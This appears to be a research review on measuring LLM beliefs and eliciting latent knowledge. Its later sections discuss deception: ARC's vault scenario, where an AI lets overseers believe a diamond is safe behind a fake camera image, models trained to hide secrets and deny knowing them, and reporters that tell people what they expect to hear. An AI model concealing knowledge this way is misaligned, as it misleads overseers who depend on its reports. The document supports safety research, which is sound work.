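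Rewording is still a problem, though its effect varies widely. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found that, for most models, probes got worse at separating true from false statements as rewording made the text more unusual for the model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the largest drop, for an "honesty" direction in models trained on wrong answers. Its AUROC was above 0.999 on the original questions but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases, so the direction mostly reflected the wording.

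Mishra and colleagues used ordinary models and changed one thing at a time. They rewrote 500 medical exam questions as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual posts. The AUROC of a probe trained on the textbook versions fell by about 0.10 on the new styles, 0.03 on new medical specialties, and 0.12 and 0.21 on two other sets of exam questions. Putting the harder set's questions into the original format showed that format didn't explain the loss on that set, so the probe probably relied partly on features of the dataset it had learned from. Its raw scores were also badly miscalibrated, so a researcher shouldn't read a probe's "70%" as a 70% chance without checking its calibration on labelled questions.

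Opinions are even further from a probe's training data. Levinstein and Herrmann say that nobody can confidently label some claims as true or false, such as claims about how a higher minimum wage affects unemployment. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on statements that are neither true nor false, and probes trained with only two labels often confidently classified these statements as one or the other. Such a probe would also return a high-confidence score for "the retirement age should rise", whether or not the model had any view on it.

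## Testing whether the probabilities behave like beliefs

Researchers can test a probe's score for "the retirement age should rise" by checking whether it fits with the model's other answers and with what the model does, even though the statement has no right answer. Accuracy isn't enough to make a number a belief, even on factual questions. An almanac that lists a 40% chance of rain for every day in April may be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't believe anything. A person who is 70% sure that it will rain thinks there is about a 30% chance of a dry day and is more likely to take an umbrella. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement covers the connection between the two probabilities, and their use requirement covers the connection to action.

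### Chances that don't sum to 100%

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should sum to 100%. For 14 models, the average sum was too high, between 104% and 117%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was too low, at 95% and 92%. When the scenario stated the chance of success, every model gave matching numbers, so the problem appeared only when a model had to estimate the chance itself.

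Cho and Koshiyama's score doesn't support their description of the 14 models as optimistic and the other two as pessimistic. The score is P(success) − (100% − P(failure)), which equals the sum of the two answers minus 100%. Swapping success and failure leaves it unchanged, and an optimistic model that always answered 80% for success and 20% for failure would score zero. The study shows that most models give an outcome and its opposite probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

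Post-training lowered these sums in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised them in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points.

### The law of total probability

A harder test uses an unknown fact that affects the answer. Suppose a newspaper, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that a textile plant won't close this year. If the Gazette is a careful source, the chance of closure is 11.4%, and if it is careless, 37.4%. The other evidence makes it 25.8% likely that the Gazette is careful. The overall chance of closure then has to be

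0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

This is the law of total probability. For an event X and possible explanations z,

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) · P(X | z)

The example comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, which tested seven current models on such problems. Each model read the records and gave every probability in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one answer to match another. Potash then compared the direct estimate of P(X) with the total implied by the model's own parts. (Scientist AI, a proposed system, would learn to make these two routes agree, and Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models already do.)

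The gap is the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. If a model's direct probability of closure were 40% but its probabilities for the parts implied 30.7%, the gap would be 0.41.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Implied total closer to the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
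| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 47% | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 43% | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 40% | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 47% | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 49% | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 39% | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 44% | 1,100 |

The best two models were off by less than two percentage points on average. The third column comes from a subset of problems that Potash worded in three ways, and it gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while Gemini's tended to stay. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help GLM more. (For Opus, Grok and GLM, the persistent gap could be zero, given the small sample.)

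Breaking a question into parts usually didn't improve the answer. The total implied by the parts was closer to the truth than the direct estimate on only 39–49% of the problems. Where the two estimates were far apart, which one was closer depended on the model. The implied total was closer on 64% of those problems for Gemini, but on only 28% for Haiku.

A large gap is still a useful warning, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be near the truth. The direct estimate's error was two to five times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Researchers can calculate the gap without an answer key, so they could use it on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

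A small gap is harder to interpret. All seven models had almost no gap when the prompt gave every number and the structure was simple, but they could have calculated each answer from scratch without holding a stable view about the plant. A model can also pass the test and still be wrong about the plant if it overrates the Gazette in every conversation. The gaps were largest when claims had several linked parts and the evidence was described in words such as "usually", where Haiku's average reached 0.80.

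The models stated these probabilities after reasoning, so the results don't directly test first-token probabilities. But the same law applies to first-token probabilities, with a reasoning path as z. In the first Canberra example, the model gave Canberra 70% when it answered immediately and 80% on average across reasoning paths. If those numbers are degrees of belief, they are inconsistent, because a reasoner that expects to be 80% sure after thinking should already be 80% sure.

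### Predicting the next change of mind

Statisticians call this the martingale property. Write b for a reasoner's present degree of belief and b′ for its belief after more evidence or thought. Then

E[b′ | b] = b

A rational reasoner can expect its confidence to change, but not to rise or fall on average. Someone who knows that tomorrow's news will probably make them more confident, without a chance of a larger drop to balance it, should raise their confidence today.

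He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the belief before it:

b′ − b = M · b + constant + error

The slope M is the score. Suppose claims to which a model first assigns a probability of 0.7 rise to 0.8 on average, and claims that start at 0.3 fall to 0.2. The change goes from −0.1 to +0.1 as the starting probability goes from 0.3 to 0.7, so M = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. He and colleagues call a positive score "belief entrenchment" because the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned.

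A score of zero doesn't guarantee that the changes are unpredictable. If 0.3 always rose to 0.4 and 0.7 always rose to 0.8, anyone could predict the next change, but the slope would be zero. A model whose probabilities never changed would also score zero, however inaccurate they were.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, on contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. With ordinary written reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on paper acceptance and 0.103 on opinions. These figures are for a single reasoning step, and the effect can add up over several. At a score of 0.1, if every step moved beliefs away from 0.5, a belief of 0.7 would reach 0.82 after five steps.

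Instructions made little difference. The average score was 0.082 when models were told to stick to their first view and 0.072 when they were told to think critically. All three negative scores came from the prompt to stick to the first view. Having two copies of a model debate gave mixed results on forecasts, and no score was clearly different from zero.

This study measured beliefs by having another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rate how strongly the text supported the claim, rather than by using token probabilities. Reasoning often starts tentatively and ends with a firm conclusion, so the ratings could become more extreme and produce positive scores even if the tested model's confidence never changed. Other models and two human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, but they read the same text, so their agreement can't rule this out.

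Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used exact answer-token probabilities to study repeated answers rather than reasoning. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text, so that each new answer followed all the earlier ones. A coherent model's average probabilities shouldn't drift, because its own answers contain no new evidence. On an example question, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

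Kim and colleagues treat the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which is hard to accept given their accuracy figures. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 50% of the time after a long run of answers, compared with 78% when it answered once. Starting the run with five independently sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but expected calibration error (ECE) was then 0.197, compared with 0.107 for the single answer. On a short version of MMLU, however, the same method roughly halved ECE. Probabilities can settle because the model has started to continue a pattern in the text, and Kim and colleagues note that passing the martingale test doesn't make a model calibrated.

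### Is the test fair to a reasoner that hasn't finished?

The martingale property comes from a theory of ideal reasoners, who already know everything that follows from their evidence, including the product of 17 and 24. A language model has to work that product out, and its probabilities should change as it calculates.

Those changes can still be unpredictable when the model hasn't finished working out the answers. Suppose a model gives each of many large numbers a 50% chance of being prime, works through a primality test, and ends up certain that half are prime and half are not. Each probability has moved by 50 percentage points, but nobody could have predicted the direction from the first answers. The rises and falls cancel out, so the average change is zero, as the martingale property requires. A model that hasn't finished can satisfy that property if its early probabilities correctly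 allow for what it has yet to work out.

A failure is hard to interpret. For example, reasoning might raise beliefs from 0.7 to 0.8. If 80% of those claims are true, the first answers were too cautious and the reasoning corrected them, lowering the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. If only 70% are true, the first answers were right and the reasoning made the model overconfident, raising the error from 0.21 to 0.22. Only the second case should be called entrenchment, but both can give a score of 0.5.

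So the test can show that the early and late probabilities are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. He and colleagues found that, on forecasts, combinations with larger scores also had larger squared errors. This supports their interpretation for forecasts, although weaker models could also do worse on both measures. This check isn't possible for opinions, where the scores were highest. There, a model that starts cautiously and then works out its view would look the same as one whose reasoning only makes it more confident in its initial answer.

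### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 act on their own confidence.

In a betting test, the models first gave their confidence in 366 forecasting questions, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Then they saw a market price, 45.4% for "yes" on that question, and had to bet up to $100. A model that gives "yes" a 70% chance should bet on "yes", because the market price is lower than that. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against it. They understood the task. When offered a bet on a fair coin with a market price of 25% for heads, GPT-4o made exactly the right bet.

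The market price is evidence too, so a sensible bettor might move their own probability towards it. That would make the bet smaller but wouldn't normally reverse it.

First-token probabilities could fail to match a model's bets even if the model bets according to its beliefs. Pal and colleagues measured these probabilities by asking for a single letter, T or F. Suppose a model thinks an event has a 40% chance and the market price implies 20%. The model should bet that the event will happen. But if training has taught it to give its best guess, it may answer F with a probability of 99%. The researcher would then record a belief of 1% and wrongly conclude that the model had bet against its own belief. This can't explain the mismatches with stated probabilities, which were also common.

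In the second test, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool when unsure. Pal and colleagues measured how strongly higher confidence went with fewer searches, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most scores were moderately positive. The scores for Llama's first-token probabilities and Mistral's stated confidence were close to zero, so these measures barely predicted when the model would search.

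In the third test, researchers challenged the model's answer with a message such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A coherent model should change its answer more often when it is less sure. On a measure of this pattern, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, the score was −0.89 when confidence was measured by the first-token probability of "true" and +0.64 when it was measured by agreement among 100 sampled answers. The model's behaviour was the same in both calculations, so at least one of these confidence measures is a poor measure of whatever guided it.

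Pal and colleagues also averaged the results for each measure:

| Measure of confidence | ECE | Consistency with actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-token probability | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Stated probability | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration doesn't ensure consistent action. That seems right, but the figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the agreement figure comes only from the challenge test with three open models. First-token probabilities averaged 0.41 in that same setting, so agreement still did better. Pal and colleagues suspect that poor measurement and inconsistent models both contribute to the mismatches, but their tests can't separate the two.

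### Dice that favour the number one

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared how models answer questions about chance with how they continue a text about it. They gave open models from early 2024 a short text about the roll of a fair six-sided die, ending with "The die lands on face", and read the probability distribution over the next token, which they call the revealed belief. For the stated answer, they asked a multiple-choice question about the probability of a given face.

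The largest models nearly always chose the right probability in the multiple-choice question, but favoured face 1 when they continued the text. The bias towards the first option was even stronger when letters replaced the faces. Mentioning an earlier roll also changed the models' probabilities for the next one, even when the rolls were described as independent. Base models did at least as well as their post-trained versions.

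Stated answers were sometimes less accurate than next-token probabilities. When the text said that a four-sided die had landed on an even number greater than 2, most models correctly gave 4 nearly all the probability as the next token. In the multiple-choice version, 10 of 11 models almost always gave a wrong answer. A researcher who looked only at the multiple-choice answers would have concluded that these models couldn't combine the two clues.

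Wagner and Abend argue that predicting text and estimating the chances of events are different tasks, so next-token probabilities may not show what a model thinks, despite the name "revealed belief". A person who invents a dice roll for a story might write "1" or "6" too often without thinking that dice are loaded. The model's bias still matters if someone uses it to simulate dice, because the simulated rolls will be uneven. To show that the model *believes* the die is unfair, researchers would need to find the same bias in its bets or advice.

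### Does a belief need to be more than a good prediction?

Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They use "credence" to mean a real internal state that helps cause behaviour, not just a number that summarises it. A model could have such states even if every current method of measuring them gave the wrong values.

They try several rules for getting from first-token probabilities to a credence. The simplest equates the credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability of "Yes" when someone asks whether he did. This leaves out other ways of assenting, such as "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up all the words for assent, and all those for denial, still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the two totals don't sum to one. Rescaling fixes the sum but also discards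 "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the claim. Starting the question with "Is it true that" may also change all the numbers, and there is no reason to prefer one wording.

No exact rule can meet all these objections, but some of them matter less in practice. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 70%, "no" 18% and "probably" 12%. However much assent "probably" expresses, the total probability of assent must lie between 70% and 82%, which is precise enough for many purposes. Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because its effect has no such limit.

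Keeling and Street also doubt the other methods. A stated percentage is one random draw from the several percentages the model might have written. Sampling many answers avoids that problem, but nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. A successful probe could in principle be detecting a desire that a claim be true rather than a belief that it is, if such desires happened to correlate with the truth.

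Interpretationism, a rival view in philosophy, makes belief much easier to establish. It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. On this view, there is no further hidden fact about what the system believes that the measurements could miss.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such predictions work. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and how a social science experiment would turn out. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, including requests for a probability, a plain decision, or a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

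For the most capable models, this number ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and some required a higher probability before acting when the prompt framed the same decision as a bet.

This is much better than Pal and colleagues found, partly because the models are newer and partly because the method is more lenient. Smolin and Wilder estimated from the data how high a model's number had to be before it acted, so a model that always acted at 60% when its instructions said 33% could still be predictable. Pal and colleagues took each stated confidence at face value. The strongest models acted at thresholds close to those in their instructions, so they did well even by the stricter standard.

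Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggests that the inferred number describes the model and not only the case. They sampled several reasoning paths for the same case and asked for probabilities after each. The choice of path explained about half of the variation in the answers, and an answer generally predicted others from the same path better than it predicted answers from a different one. A patient's age and blood pressure could push all 16 answers in the same direction without the model having a belief, but these details were the same on every path, so they can't alone explain the differences between paths.

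The number therefore seems to track a state the model reaches by reasoning. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept this and still deny that the state is a belief. But if it is a belief, it belongs to a particular conversation as well as to the model, so two runs of the same model can hold different beliefs about the same question.

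## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a model holds a belief in a particular conversation, it may not report it there. Researchers can notice this when they have an answer key, as they did in nearly all the experiments so far. Noticing it is much harder when the model has information that nobody can check.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the vault's sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a proposed plan. People approve the plans whose forecasts show the diamond still on its pedestal.

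Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while a fake image plays in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would look perfect. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fake image. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the predictor to report such facts.

An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label only the cases they understand, so the reporter has to generalise from those to the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* answers according to how the predictor internally represents the vault, while a *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude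 from the footage.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a fake image | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, so both reporters fit them equally well. If the labellers make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

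ARC wants a training method with no conceivable counterexample. A method that fails this standard might still work on most real models. But in the case in the third row, the answers alone wouldn't show that the method had stopped working.

### Ninety-five votes out of a hundred

Averaging over reasoning paths helps if the model hasn't already worked out the answer. For example, it might have to go through a plan step by step to find that step 14 cuts the camera's cable. But averaging can't correct a human error that appears in every path, or a false report that the model learned to give in training.

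Suppose the diamond is gone and the model's activations represent this. A researcher samples 100 reasoning paths, and 95 end with the answer that the diamond is still there. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, and 10,000 paths would reduce it to about 0.2. The 95% figure is a good estimate of how often the model gives that answer, but it could be useless as evidence about the diamond.

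Imagine that the researcher began with a 10% suspicion of theft. If each path were an independent witness who is right 60% of the time, the votes would favour the diamond being there by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(95 − 5) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁵

and the suspicion should vanish. If the model gives this answer on 95% of paths whether or not the diamond is there, the factor is 1, and the suspicion should stay at 10%. The researcher would see the same 95 votes in both cases.

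The five dissenting paths could be more informative than the majority. Suppose that tests on known cases had shown that the model reports a theft on 5% of paths when there is one and on 1% when there isn't. Five such reports in 100 would then favour theft by a factor of

(0.05 / 0.01)⁵ × (0.95 / 0.99)⁹⁵ ≈ 62

which raises the suspicion from 10% to 87%. A majority vote would discard this evidence. Using it requires the two rates, though, and researchers can measure those only on thefts that people are able to detect. The rates might be quite different for the others.

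### Is an immediate answer more candid?

Requiring a model to answer with its first token might prevent it from lying. Lying seems to take more work than telling the truth, because the model has to find the true answer, decide to hide it and choose something else to say. One pass through the layers might be enough only to find the true answer.

However, a model can give many false answers without composing them first. Training can make "No" the most likely first token after a certain question, without a separate step in which the model decides to hide anything. A model can also repeat a popular misconception quickly. In the vault example, the false answer may even be easier to compute. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, considers cases in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. In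 such cases, allowing less computation would favour the dishonest reporter. Some models can also do a lot of computation before their first word, as GPT-6 Astra's results on multi-step questions show.

There is some evidence that a misleading prompt can distort a model's immediate answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of their models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, even though it had no opportunity to reason before answering. It was probably imitating the pattern in the prompt rather than concealing something, but answering immediately did not ensure that its first token reflected what it knew.

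A direct test would be to train a model to hide a fact it knows, then compare its immediate answers with its answers after reasoning. The test would also need a copy of the model that never learned the fact, to show how often guessing succeeds.

### Models with secrets that researchers put there

Researchers can know what a model is hiding if they train the secret into it themselves. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a game like Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. For example, one model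 gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret using different methods.

*Asking directly* fails in these models, because the researchers trained them to deny the secret.

Starting the reply for the model, as Cappelletti and colleagues did on exam questions, was the most effective approach in all three settings of the second study. This gives only limited support to the idea that immediate answers are candid. A reply that already begins "The user's gender is" leaves no natural place for a denial, so the opening probably matters more than the lack of time.

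Reading the activations also recovered the Taboo model's secret word. One technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which tokens that layer already favours. Another uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break the activations down into many simpler features. Methods that used only the model's text recovered the word too.

These results show that a model can deny having information that is still in it, and that extracting the information isn't always hard. But the researchers had implanted narrow secrets and knew what kind of secret to look for. With a secret such as gender, a completion would be right about half the time by chance, so one correct completion proves little. A model that learned to conceal something during ordinary training might do so in a way these methods don't catch.

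### Looking for consistency without labels

A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness as ARC's reporter, because it can learn what people believe. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested. They make pairs of opposite statements by answering each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". Before fitting the probe, they subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

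They tested it on ten sets of questions. The results in the first column are corrected for the models' bias towards one of the two answers.

| Model | Model's own answer | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
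| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS also kept its accuracy when the misleading questions made UnifiedQA's own answers worse, as a method for eliciting latent knowledge should. But the average gain was modest. GPT-J, the only one of these models built like today's chatbots, reached 61.7%, where guessing would get 50%. CCS also sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better against the answer key, so they still needed one bit of information from the correct answers.

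The probe's output isn't a degree of belief either. The quantity that CCS minimises is 0.16 when the probe gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 40%, but only 0.0001 when it gives them 99% and 1%. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, however unsure the language model is.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method's goal doesn't single out knowledge at all. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with h equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Let the probe give the "Yes" version a probability of h and the "No" version 1 − h. The two always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the probe has a perfect score:

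(1 − h − (1 − h))² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The proof shows that such a probe is allowed, not that training will find it, so they also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

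This result matters for eliciting latent knowledge even if the prompt's wording strongly encouraged the model to follow Alice, because a human simulator imitates the kind of observer everyone trusts, and such observers are common in real text. The activations still contained information about the review itself, but CCS missed it because Alice's opinion was more prominent.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

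*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by requiring much more consistency. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels thousands of statements as true or false and looks for the set of labels that best predict one another. It works on base models and uses first-token probabilities. The prompt shows other statements with their current labels, and the model gives a probability for "True" or "False" without reasoning first.

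For a set D of statements x_i with labels y_i, ICM tries to maximise

U(D) = α · Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled statements) − I(D)

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions between pairs of labels, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked true. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

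Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The labels false, true, false, true fit a single idea of harmlessness, so each one helps predict the others.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

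1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Repeat with a gradually smaller T, so that the search becomes less willing to accept a worse set.

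Here T is a setting of the search and has nothing to do with the model's sampling temperature.

Step 3 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. Suppose the model gives each of the four sensible labels above a probability of 90%. With α = 50, U is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. Labelling all four statements true would make the labels even easier to predict. If the model gave each one 95%, the first term would be about −10. The formula counts each of the two contradictions twice, so it subtracts 4 and U is about −14. The absurd labelling would still score higher than the sensible one.

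Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels ICM found. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of models trained on other labels.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Telling an author's gender from a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
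| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The blog task comes closest to the problem ARC posed, because people were right only 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's performance. Random labels with the same accuracy as ICM's worked less well, so the labels' coherence mattered as well as their accuracy.

ICM fails when the intended concept isn't already natural to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A private taste like that isn't latent knowledge, so the failure is reasonable. But it shows ICM finds the reading of a task that is most natural to the model, which may differ from the researcher's.

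### How much of the gain was hidden knowledge?

Much simpler methods recover most of ICM's gains. In a follow-up on the same tasks, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with *random* labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between the model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about which statements are true and mainly show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take, so a large part of the gap came from format.

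Part of it came from a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which makes Llama models predict a number instead of "True" or "False".

A simple method closed 83–100% of the gap by using the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and removing contradictions between rounds. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the task of choosing the better reply, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They would have needed an answer key to know when to stop.

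They also found that correct answers leaked into the TruthfulQA test. One question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The consistency rule required all answers with the same ground-truth label to get the same assigned label. If the model confidently labels Rome wrong, the rule marks London and Moscow wrong too.

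The tasks in these studies were also fairly easy for this kind of method, because truth was the most prominent difference between the statements. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tasks in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and tested CCS and several other methods on them. They used the simple repeated-prediction method instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and is about as accurate. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct.

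Another of their tests is directly relevant to surveys. They mixed maths solutions with political claims about what *ought* to happen, which have no correct label. A good method should give high confidence on the maths and low confidence on the politics. Every label-free method they tried gave about the same confidence on both.

Maximizing coherence can also recover somebody else's opinions. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to a model told to answer as various personas, such as people from particular countries. On one set of survey questions, examples labelled by ICM led to 71.7% accuracy in predicting the persona's answers, compared with 71.2% for examples with the real answers. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes the method less reliable for finding out what the model itself believes. A careful person watching the vault's camera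 would also have coherent views, and ICM could recover those instead of the model's.

A commenter on the forum announcement *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* saw something similar when labelling a set of moral dilemmas. The labels divided the dilemmas into one group about restraint and keeping to one's principles and another about assertive, risky action. This division is coherent, but it doesn't show which side the model would take. In the same discussion, another participant described the case that matters most for latent knowledge, an AI that knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. Canavan and colleagues didn't test models that deliberately resist elicitation.

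### Training the two routes to agree

ICM searches for coherence in a model that already exists. LawZero, a research organisation, proposes to train a system for it from the start. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe this Scientist AI as having two parts. The Predictor estimates how probable a statement y is in a context x. The Explainer proposes other statements z that would help to settle the question, such as a sketch of a proof when y is a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over the explanations:

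Q(y | x) = Σ_z Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

This looks like the average over reasoning paths, but the weights mean something different. In the path average, p(z | q) is the probability that the model *writes* a certain text, while Q(z | x) is supposed to be the probability that an explanation is *true*. A model that has learned to write reassuring reasoning would put most of the weight on reassuring paths, whereas the Scientist AI should weight the explanation that the camera image is fake by the evidence for it.

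In the vault, suppose the Predictor directly gives the diamond a 95% chance of being on the pedestal. It also gives a fake image a 30% chance, and puts the chance that the diamond is there at 10% if the image is fake and 98% if it is real. The average is then

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.716

The training penalises the disagreement between 95% and 72%, but that penalty alone doesn't favour the honest correction. The Predictor could correct it honestly by lowering the direct answer to 72%, which would alert the guards. It could also lower the chance of a fake image from 30% to about 3%, and then both routes would give 95%.

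LawZero responds that the training has a second requirement. According to Potash, only the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a starting distribution and all the data, minimises the full objective. This is an important difference from CCS, because any yes-or-no property can satisfy the CCS goal. The statements also come with their context. "A guard reported that the diamond is safe" can be true when "the diamond is safe" is false, and a system that keeps the two apart can learn that guards are sometimes wrong.

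One objection is that a real network will only approximate the posterior, and the arguments for the proposal's accuracy and safety both depend on that approximation. Potash's tests suggest what can go wrong. The inconsistencies that persisted across wordings mostly differed from question to question, so averaging would leave them in the result and no fixed correction could remove them. However, those models had no training of the kind LawZero proposes, so their failures are better evidence that the training is needed than that it wouldn't work.

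The average also depends on which explanations the Explainer generates. If it draws ten explanations and a fake image has a 3% chance of coming up each time, it will miss the fake 74% of the time. Both routes could then give similar high numbers because neither included that possibility.

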